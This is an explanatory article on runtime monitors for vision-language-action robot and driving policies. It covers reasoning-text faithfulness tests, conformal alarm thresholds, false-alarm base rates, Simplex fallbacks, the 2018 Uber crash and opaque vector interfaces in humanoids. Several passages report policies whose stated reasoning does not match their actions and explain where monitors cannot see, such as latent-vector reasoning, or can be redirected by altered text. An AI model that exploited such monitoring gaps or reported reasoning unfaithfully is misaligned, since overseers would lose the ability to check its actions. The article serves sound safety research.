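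SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs on familiar tasks, and in more than 91% when Wu and colleagues reworded the instructions. With a new background and camera angle, it succeeded in only 45%, but beat the next-best method by over 17%. On new combinations of familiar steps, it beat other methods by up to 15%.

All these tests took place in simulation, and SEAL predicted the outcomes with the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, whose predictions would contain errors. Choosing among ten sequences took 347 milliseconds. SEAL also takes the plan as given, so if the text names the white box, SEAL selects actions that pick up that box.

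Whether a car's planned path matches its reasoning text depends on the shape of the road. A car that moves left within its lane can end up further to the right if the road bends that way. The monitor by Yu, Feng and Elbaum therefore describes the planned path relative to the lane and uses a language model to judge whether it matches the text. Across four language models, the F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.56 to 0.62 with plain coordinates and 0.65 to 0.82 with the lane information.

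Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match their paths. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. But 19 of the 26 mismatches were false alarms, and people had already removed the unreliable texts by hand, which a monitor in a moving car would have to do itself.

Karnik and colleagues measured whether DeepThinkVLA's gripper moved as its reasoning text described. When the text said the robot would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way during the next chunk in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15% and hardly moved in 76%. The cases with little movement may not be mismatches, because the arm may still be approaching the object. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of a mismatch. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

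### Does the text cause the action?

Reasoning text can match an action without affecting it, for example if the network derives both from the same images. To test for an effect, researchers change the text, keep the images the same and check whether the action changes.

Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving VLAs. If *d* is the average distance between the original path and the path after an edit, they calculated

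Δ = *d*(changed meaning) − *d*(same meaning in other words).

The subtraction removes the effect of rewording alone. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows results for the three models they tested on the same recorded drives. For the "reversed decision" column, a language model rewrote the text to call for a different manoeuvre, such as moving right instead of left.

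| Model | Path went to the stated side | Δ, reversed decision | Change with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's texts predict its direction well, but reversing them barely moves the path. Deleting the text moved the path by 0.67 metres, so this model depends more on having some text than on its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responds most to a reversed decision, although its texts predict the side no better than chance. This may understate how well they predict it, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side from the path's endpoint, where a bend in the road can hide a small movement within the lane.

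Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 gave conflicting results. According to Yu, Feng and Elbaum's summary, *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the model's reasoning text shapes its actions. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory texts left the model's path unchanged, but the test used only one scene.

Karnik and colleagues also used TRUST to correct the text. When TRUST predicts that the text will be incorrect, it takes the ten most likely next words and raises the probability of those that should lead to a correct text. This increased the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0% but took 81% more computing time. They then ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 888 simulated drives. On the 300 where the uncorrected policy had strayed furthest from the recorded path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, or from 46 drives to 32. Over all 888 drives, the published percentages correspond to a fall from 144 to 136,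 so collisions on the other 588 must have risen slightly, from 98 to 104.

More accurate reasoning texts did not improve DeepThinkVLA's success rate. TRUST raised the accuracy of the texts' claims about whether the robot was holding an object from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated runs went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 runs, the policy succeeded 86 times with its own texts, 89 times with correct ones, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with none. Differences this small could be due to chance.

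Trinh and colleagues found a large effect in the same policy. They changed the object in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and let the policy generate its text from the changed instruction. Success fell by 85.8 points. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text that the policy generates from the correct one, success recovered by 47.8 points. With the correct instruction and the wrong object in the text, success fell by 20.8 points.

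The two results are compatible. In Trinh and colleagues' main test, the ten tasks share one scene, so the images don't reveal the goal. When the instruction was wrong, only the reasoning text identified the goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so better reasoning text could add less. As in the shared scene, images of the warehouse shelf alone don't determine which box to pick. If the VLA's reasoning text can redirect the arm there, anyone who can alter that text before the policy computes the action can redirect the arm too.

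### Checking each step from scene to action

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue that agreement between text and action is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful text, meaning one that reflects how the policy reached its decision. For example, a car's text might read "a lorry blocks the lane, so change lanes" when there is no lorry. If the car then changes lanes, a monitor that compares only text and action would raise no alarm.

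They divide the text into a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, and check five links. Gemini, a vision-language model, judged about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The table gives the pass rates for two versions of a policy. Training rewarded the first version only for accurate paths and the second also for consistency, as scored by a smaller network called Pinocchio.

| Check | Accurate paths only | With Pinocchio |
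|---|---|---|
| Description fits the scene | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows from the description | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The weakest links are between the images and the description and between the justification and the path, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot check either. The second version's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Its consistency may have improved partly because Pinocchio adapted to Gemini's judgements by learning from labels that Gemini produced. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

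Even a text that passes all five checks may not have caused the action. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could produce a consistent text and still compute the path without using it. When they compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, they found that further training often improved the path while the text stayed the same or got worse.

Another test used 66 images with inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The policy trained with Pinocchio planned a suitable path in 32% of these scenes and recognised the hazard in its reasoning text in 18%. It did both in five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for Alpamayo 1.5, so the published 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes.

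### Reasoning without words

Policies generate text one token at a time, which takes too long for many robots. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) reports 8.4 seconds per step for embodied chain-of-thought, compared with 0.37 seconds for its own method, which replaces the text with selected visual information.

Other policies replace the words with continuous vectors, which the network computes and feeds back into itself without turning them into text. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, reduced about 250 text tokens to roughly six vectors and cut the computing time by up to 89.3%. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, give a reason besides speed. They argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks and contributes little to the next chunk. On two real robots, their policy completed 40.4% and 26.3% more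 subtasks than π0.5.

When a policy reasons in vectors instead of text, a monitor has no written plan to compare with the instruction. It can only probe the vectors, as it would other activations. The vectors don't always represent sentences. *LaST₀* (2026), for example, trains them to predict future images, 3D points and joint positions.

*Fast-ThinkAct* includes a way to turn the vectors back into words. A language model called the verbalizer learns from pairs of texts by a teacher model, a better one τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻. If *z* now stands for the vectors, training increases

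log [*p*(τ⁺ | *z*) / *p*(τ⁺)] − log [*p*(τ⁻ | *z*) / *p*(τ⁻)],

where *p*(τ) is the text's probability without the vectors. If the vectors make the better text ten times more probable and the worse one twice as probable, the difference is log 10 − log 2, or about 1.6.

This training encourages vectors that the verbalizer can turn into good reasoning, but it never compares the decoded text with the robot's movement. The part of the network that computes the actions reads internal values from a separate set of tokens that come after the vectors, rather than reading the vectors directly. The verbalizer could therefore produce a sensible plan while the arm does something else. *Fast-ThinkAct* uses the verbalizer only during training and, optionally, to help people interpret the policy.

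*TacitVLA* (2026) keeps ordinary text in training, but its policy generates none before acting. The policy writes text only in tasks that require memory, where it needs a record of what it has done. It writes each entry while the robot is already moving, so a monitor could read the entry, but not in time to prevent that movement.

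## From score to alarm: thresholds, false alarms and time to react

ReAP, SAFE and the progress probe each compute a score that should rise when the policy is failing, but an engineer has to choose the threshold at which the robot stops. If the threshold is too low, the warehouse robot halts during good picks, and if it is too high, the alarm comes after the box has hit the floor or not at all.

### A threshold from 50 successful runs

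Many engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a limit with a known error rate. It needs only successful runs, because only an alarm in a successful run is false. Suppose an engineer has recorded 50 successful picks and will accept false alarms on 5% of successful picks:

1. The engineer notes the highest score in each run. Only this peak matters, because the alarm sounds as soon as any score exceeds the threshold.
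2. They sort the 50 peaks from smallest to largest.
3. They compute *k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where *n* is the number of runs, α is the target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here 0.95 × 51 is 48.45, so *k* is 49.
4. The 49th smallest peak becomes the threshold.

Suppose the next pick also succeeds, under the same conditions as the first 50. If all 51 peaks are ranked from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a chance of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the engineer had used the 48th smallest peak as the threshold, the chance would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

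The formula also implies a minimum number of runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. With 18 runs, *k* would still be 19, which is more than the number of peaks, so none could serve as the threshold. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs.

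The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineer might have recorded. If the peaks in a set happen to be low, the threshold is low too. The robot's long-run false alarm rate has about a 28% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 3% chance of exceeding 10%. With 19 runs, the chance of exceeding 10% rises to about 14%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor whose scores are unrelated to failure can meet the 5% target and still miss almost every failure.

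The false-alarm rate per run also depends on whether the engineer ranks whole runs or single decisions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to single decisions. Its monitor rewords the instruction several ways and measures how much the policy's actions differ. If 10% of the decisions in successful runs exceed the threshold and a run has 15 independent decisions, 79% of successful runs contain at least one false alarm.

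### FAIL-Detect and a threshold that moves

Some phases of a task produce higher scores than others, even in successful runs. *FAIL-Detect*, a method from the Toyota Research Institute, therefore changes its threshold during the run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, build the threshold from two groups of successful runs. The first group gives the average score μ(*t*) at each moment *t*. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which the score rises above that average. They then choose a margin *h* that covers 95% of these amounts. In the simplest version, the threshold is μ(*t*) + *h*.

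Suppose the average score is 1 while the arm reaches, 4 while it grasps and 2 while it lifts, and *h* is 1.5. The thresholds are then 2.5, 5.5 and 3.5. A score of 3 raises an alarm during the reach but not during the grasp. A constant threshold high enough for the grasp would miss that score during the reach. Because *h* comes from each run's largest deviation, the 5% target still applies to the whole run.

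Xu and colleagues combined this threshold with several scores that didn't need failed runs for training. Their own score comes from a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise of a known size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger outputs, so the size of the output serves as the score.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. An engineer, who has to pick one score in advance, would probably do somewhat worse. The new score took about 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended.

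### When the next run is not like the last fifty

The argument about 51 equally likely places holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the others. When Li and colleagues set a 10% threshold on one group of simulated tasks and used it on another, 39% of decisions exceeded it.

On the real robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel at the start or replaced it with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, some versions of the monitor raised an alarm on nearly every successful run. The robot was often slow or jerky even when it succeeded, which raised its scores. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but an engineer has to collect those runs first. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked after the camera moved by 10 centimetres.

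A monitor can also change the conditions it runs under. Li and colleagues tested a controller that requested new actions from the policy sooner whenever the score was high, so it made more of its decisions at difficult moments. The share of decisions with scores above a 10% threshold was 15.6% with the ordinary controller and 33.3% with this one.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this after every successful run:

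τ ← τ + η(*A* − α).

Here τ is the threshold, η is the step size, and *A* is 1 if the run caused an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs causes an alarm.

In simulation, this rule kept the overall false alarm rate between 8% and 9%, but the rate reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The formal guarantee is that after *N* successful runs, the false alarm rate lies within 21/*N* of the target. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 runs, but 21 points after 100, which is too wide to be useful. Applying the rule also requires knowing whether each alarm was false, but if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded.

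A threshold stops being useful when failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones. Jadhav and colleagues tested a fixed monitor on recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. Its AUROC was 0.62 on the original task and 0.54 after the task and policy version changed. When they retrained the monitor's last layer after each run, its AUROC was 0.66 after the change but only 0.56 on the original task.

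### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of the warehouse robot's picks fail, and its monitor catches 90% of the failures with a 10% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 picks, 20 fail and the monitor catches 18 of them. It also raises an alarm on 98 of the 980 successful picks. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

The same calculation as a formula, with failure rate *p*, share of failures caught *d* and false alarm rate *f*, is

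share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This monitor's balanced accuracy of 0.90 is better than most published results for learned policies. But its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half its alarms to be real.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) gives the figures for two thresholds of one monitor. It scored 2,772 simulated runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. The last two columns follow from the formula:

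| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms, 4.9% failures as in the test | Real alarms, 2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 2.0% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 6.1% | 45% | 24% |

The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures but also produces about 108 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm wastes a minute and a dropped box wastes thirty, the lower threshold saves about nine hours over these runs, assuming that every alarm comes in time to prevent the failure.

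Engineers face the same choice when they combine two scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the paper on FIPER, recommends raising an alarm only when both the images and the actions look unusual. This rule still predicted 91% of the failures. Raising an alarm when either looks unusual gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but it interrupts more successful runs. The paper suggests this more sensitive rule for robots that could hurt someone or break expensive objects.

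A test with many failures can make false alarms look rare. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a monitor caught all 208 failures in 400 simulated runs and raised an alarm on 18% of the successes, so about 86% of its alarms were real. If only 2% of runs failed, about 10% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

### Early, late or lucky

The usual way of scoring monitors does not account for when the alarm comes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, for example, counts an alarm at any point in a failed run as a correct detection and reports the time separately, so a warning two seconds before a box falls counts the same as one after it has landed.

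To judge an alarm's timing, researchers need to mark when the failure began. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the start of failure as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. An alarm before this moment may be right only by chance. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 30% of all runs would flag 30% of the failures, many of them long before anything went wrong.

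Researchers count such alarms in different ways. Liu and colleagues treat them as advance warning and credit ReAP for them. With π0, however, they found that monitors that raised alarms earlier than ReAP also raised far more false alarms, which would be expected if some of the early alarms were luck. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* reports early alarms separately and leaves them out of the detection rate.

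With OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the alarms from Ahmed and colleagues' monitor came before the failure began. They count this in the monitor's favor, as evidence that it responds to the failure itself, but at least 79% of the alarms came too late to prevent the first mistake.

A fairer test compares failed and successful runs over the same period. Jadhav and colleagues counted only alarms raised within the duration of each task's shortest successful run. On one group of simulated tasks, their monitor had raised an alarm by then in 48% of the failed runs and 7.3% of the successful ones. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have had similar rates for both.

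Even a genuine early warning may come too late for the robot to act on it. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the last moment at which an emergency stop still works. Their robot arm carries a box on a flat tray at full speed, and a run fails if the box falls off. They replay each failed run with a stop halfway through. If the box still falls, they try an earlier stop, and otherwise a later one, until they have narrowed the search to a single time step. The method assumes that any stop before that moment would also have worked, although a sudden stop can itself throw a box off a tray.

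Any alarm after the last effective moment counts as an error. On the real arm, the best version of the monitor caught about 98% of the failures, and 94% of its alarms were correct, in a test where about half the runs failed. On average, the correct alarms came 93% of the way to the last effective moment. If that moment is 0.8 seconds into the movement, the average correct alarm leaves 56 milliseconds for the signal to reach the brakes.

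In the same tests, every version of FAIL-Detect raised an alarm on every run. A threshold calibrated on comparable successful runs should have avoided false alarms on most of the successful test runs, so the calibration runs probably didn't match the test runs.

### What a clock can predict

Failed runs in simulation usually last until the time limit, so a monitor that only tracks elapsed time can look excellent. Jadhav and colleagues found that on one group of tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, such a monitor would catch every failure with false alarms on about 10% of successes. When they considered only the period before the shortest successful run ended, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

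Li and colleagues found the same on 500 runs of a modified version of these tasks. The number of times the policy had computed new actions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.999. When they limited the comparison to the first five decisions, the real monitors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A published AUROC above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence unless the test controls for run length.

A timer can still be a useful backup for detecting a stalled robot, but it is slow. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. Its alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their monitor.

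### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second under the control of a learned policy that takes a new image every 0.5 seconds. A monitor checks each new output, which takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 3 metres per second every second. In the worst case, a pallet slides into its path just after the policy has taken an image:

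| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Monitor's check | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
| Braking | 0.5 s | 0.375 m |
| Total | 1.2 s | 1.425 m |

The robot needs about 1.4 metres, and it covers almost three quarters of that before the brakes engage. In general, the stopping distance is

*s* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *T* the total delay and *a* the deceleration. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they cover another 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds, so the gap has to be about 3.2 metres.

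Measures that reduce false alarms often lengthen the delay. If the monitor waits for three high scores in a row, it needs two more images, which adds one second and 1.5 metres of travel. If it used a STAC check that takes 1.45 seconds, the robot would travel another 2.2 metres before the monitor had a score.

Driving more slowly reduces both terms in the formula. At 0.75 metres per second, the robot stops within about 0.6 metres. If it can see only one metre ahead, the formula gives a top speed of about 1.1 metres per second.

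### Handing control to a simpler controller

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that a monitor can't pause the physical world while it decides. It has to act while a safe way out still exists. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds a whole system around this requirement. It has three parts:

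- a capable but unverified controller, such as a learned policy, which normally runs the robot;
- a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as one that brakes in a straight line;
- a monitor that switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

The driving robot's stopping distance defines the switching point. Suppose the monitor reads a laser scanner directly instead of waiting for the policy's output, and the total delay is 0.15 seconds. The robot then travels 0.225 metres during the delay and 0.375 metres while braking. Whatever the policy outputs, the monitor can leave it in control until a stationary obstacle is 0.6 metres away, and the robot will still stop in time if the scanner and the brakes work as assumed.

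Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the braking controller, not the neural network. They also need a rule for handing control back. If the policy regained control at 0.61 metres, the robot could switch back and forth many times a second, so the return distance should be clearly larger.

Runtime assurance is the general name for such designs. The aviation standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones, describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft within safe limits. A monitor checks the aircraft's state against these limits and passes control from the complex function to a recovery function when necessary. Developers must show that the recovery function works from any state in which the monitor might switch to it.

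Könighofer and colleagues' survey covers a related technique called a shield, which blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge. Engineers can compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and a model of the robot's surroundings. When positions and speeds are continuous, no general method can find a shield that blocks only unsafe actions, so practical shields also block some safe ones. Some methods check actions while the robot is running but have no limit on computing time, so they suit only robots that can safely wait.

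All these guarantees depend on a written rule, which a learned grasp doesn't have. An engineer can still use a failure score to trigger the fallback during a grasp, but the conformal threshold then limits only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the robot switches in time.

### A robot that falls when its power is cut

Braking works as a fallback for the warehouse robot because its wheeled base is stable at rest. The fallback still has to suit the task, because an arm that loses power in mid-air may sag or drop its load unless it has brakes and a gripper that stays closed.

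A walking humanoid has no such resting state. It stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anything within about 1.7 metres of its feet. If a person is standing next to it, cutting the power may be more dangerous than the movement that caused the alarm.

An aircraft can't switch off in mid-air either, so its recovery function has to keep flying it. The equivalent for a humanoid would be to take one or two more steps and lower itself to a stable crouch before cutting the power. The extra steps add to the stopping distance. The fallback also needs working motors and balance sensors, as well as firm ground, so it fails in some of the situations that call for it. If the robot slips on a wet floor, for example, it has to crouch on that same floor. And because balancing is complicated,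 the fallback is much harder to verify than a brake.

Suppliers are trying to reduce the risk by detecting problems earlier. According to a 2026 Business Report summary of Bloomberg reporting, Nvidia is adapting its self-driving car safety systems to humanoids under the name Halos. The system combines the robot's own computer with sensors outside the robot, so that one part can override another's errors. An outside camera could detect a person behind the robot early enough for the robot to slow down. But the robot still needs a safe movement to switch to after an override, and the summary mentions fail-safes without describing how a walking robot would come to rest.

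## How a robot's architecture hides what a monitor needs

A fallback helps only if the alarm comes in time, and the robot's software may discard the signal the alarm depends on. Every component passes on less than it has computed. The warehouse robot's detector, for example, reduces a large image to a short list of boxes. Such reductions make software faster and easier to build but limit what a monitor can detect.

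### What a monitor cannot recover

Information theory expresses this limit as the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the situation a component has detected, *Y* the message it publishes, and *Z* anything a monitor computes from *Y* alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. However a monitor processes a message, the result can't contain more information about the situation than the message did.

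Suppose the detector distinguishes four equally likely situations: a person or a trolley, either crossing the aisle or standing beside it. Describing the situation takes two bits. If the detector publishes only "person" or "trolley", its message contains one bit, the type of object. A monitor that relies on this message to predict whether the object is crossing will be right half the time, even with a huge neural network.

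The limit applies only to a monitor with no other source of information. A monitor with its own laser scanner can measure the movement directly. A monitor can also combine messages to learn something that no single message contains, such as by estimating speed from two positions recorded a second apart.

The inequality is also only about how much information there is, not how easy it is to use. Reducing an image to the word "person" discards almost all of its information, but an engineer can write a safety rule about the word and not about the pixels.

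### The 2018 Uber crash

Engineers often divide self-driving software into perception, prediction and planning, and perception passes on a list of objects. If the detector rates an object as 45% likely to be a bicycle, 40% a pedestrian and 15% something else, the list may label it only "bicycle". The entry would be the same if the detector were 99% certain, so a monitor that reads only the list can't tell these cases apart.

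Software can also discard an object's history. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the software had processed her.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane. When the label changed, the software no longer used the earlier positions. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary.

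| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
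| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Besides losing her track history, the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label stayed the same long enough to give the software a short track, it still predicted that she would follow the lane like a vehicle or a bicycle.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed all braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but the software did not alert her at the start of this second, and she was looking down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

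During the trip, the driving software reported no sensor or system failures, so a monitor that only checked whether each module was working would have found no fault. A monitor that read the predicted paths would have found no warning sign until the last second and a half.

However, the software kept tracking the woman's position until the crash. A monitor that stored these positions regardless of how the software labelled her could have calculated her movement. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the laser scanner had tracked her for 1.3 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second to cover about 2 metres. The car was still 74 metres away, and a simple calculation puts its stopping distance at about 42 metres, even under the software's own braking limits.

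Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. That version also labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away and allowed for people crossing between crosswalks, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

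The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which didn't depend on Uber's object list. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, worked with Volvo on a priority rule and left Volvo's system on.

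### When a slow network steers a fast one

In many humanoid robots, the most important interface is a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, unlike an object list, which at least contains words and positions.

Large vision-language networks are too slow to keep a humanoid balanced, so developers often pair one with a smaller, faster network. *GR00T N1* (2025) calls the slow network "System 2" and the fast one "System 1", after psychology's terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. System 2 interprets the images and the instruction and passes its result to System 1, which produces the movement.

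Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeVERB*, connected two such networks through a vector *z*. The slow network computes *z* ten times a second from the camera images *I* and the instruction *c*. The fast network outputs joint commands *a* fifty times a second, based on *z*, the robot's readings of its own body *p* and the previous command *a*′:

*z* ~ ρ(*z* | *I*, *c*), and then *a* ~ τ(*a* | *z*, *p*, *a*′).

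The fast network receives no images, so any information it needs about a chair or a table has to be in *z*. If the robot sits down in the wrong place, the slow network may have chosen the wrong chair, or the fast one may have carried out the right choice badly. A monitor that reads only the joint commands can't distinguish these failures. If it also reads *z*, it still needs a way to interpret the numbers.

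Xue and colleagues chose a vector because explicit commands, such as a walking speed or a hand position, can't easily express whole-body movements like sitting down. Explicit commands can also specify movements the robot can't make, which leads to jerky motion. Their system succeeded in 58.5% of the tasks in their benchmark, 7.8 times the rate of a simpler two-level system. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the vector.

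The humanoid robot maker Figure uses a similar design. According to Figure's *Helix*, a network with seven billion parameters runs seven to nine times a second and condenses everything relevant to the task into one vector. A second network, with 80 million parameters, takes this vector as input and outputs 200 commands a second, so it uses each vector for 22 to 29 commands.

The slow network keeps overwriting the vector in memory that both networks share, so a monitor that subscribes to messages or captures network packets never receives it. Unless a program on the robot copies each vector before the next one overwrites it, investigators can't later find out which vector steered a particular movement.

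In Helix, the fast network also receives camera images, so even a complete record of the vectors would omit some of the visual information behind a movement. Figure trained the two networks together to reproduce demonstrated actions. This training favors vectors that help the fast network, whether or not they match concepts that people use.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added for balance and coordination, that runs 1,000 times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. An engineer can add a line to such code to log, for example, which foot is carrying the robot's weight. In a network, that information may exist only as a pattern across many activations. The third network's input from the network above it is easier to monitor because it consists of target joint positions.

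### What the numbers between two networks contain

The robotics club ETHRC examined this type of interface in GR00T N1.6. For this later version, NVIDIA (2025) changed the vision-language model and doubled the number of layers in the action network. According to ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, the slow network passes on 107 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, a total of 219,136 numbers. The fast network uses these to produce eight actions of seven numbers each. A monitor outside the policy receives only the 56 numbers in those actions. ETHRC read all 219,136 by running code inside the policy's process.

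In the first test, a simulated arm tried 20 times to pick up a can. ETHRC averaged the 107 vectors at each step and measured how similar the averages were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarities ranged from 0.55 to 1, while similarities between the action chunks ranged from −0.55 to 1. The two sets of similarities were only weakly correlated (0.16). ETHRC concluded that the interface hardly changes with the action.

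The interface can still carry information about the task. If all the vectors share one large component, they look alike even when small differences between them matter. A second write-up with the same main title supports this explanation. In it, ETHRC placed a bottle, a can and an orange in all six possible orders and had the arm pick up each one. Linear probes on the averaged vectors, tested on an arrangement left out of their training, identified the target object 99.8% of the time and its position 96.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time for each.

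For a monitor on the warehouse robot, the second figure is more interesting than the first. The interface includes vectors for the words of the instruction, so a probe can identify the object from those, whatever the arm is about to do. To identify the position, the probe needs either information linking the instruction to the scene or images in which the arm is already approaching the target.

ETHRC used only successful runs, in which the arm always picked up the object named in the instruction. The results therefore don't show whether a probe could detect an arm reaching for the wrong object. ETHRC plans to change the instruction but not the scene, which would show how much of the signal comes from the wording, but a test on failed runs would still be necessary to find out whether a probe can detect the error.

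### Policies that return only action chunks

A customer who buys a policy as a remote service can't read any of these vectors. The robot sends images and an instruction to a server and gets back an action chunk. The customer can't tell from the chunk whether the policy was undecided between two boxes, and if the policy reasons in vectors, there is no reasoning text to read either.

The way such a service handles delays can remove a signal from the chunks. The robot maker Humanoid runs its VLA both on the robot and in the cloud. Humanoid's *KinetIQ* explains that each chunk covers one to two seconds and that the policy computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. To prevent jerks at the transition, the policy receives the actions that the robot will execute in the meantime and learns to copy them into the new chunk and continue smoothly.

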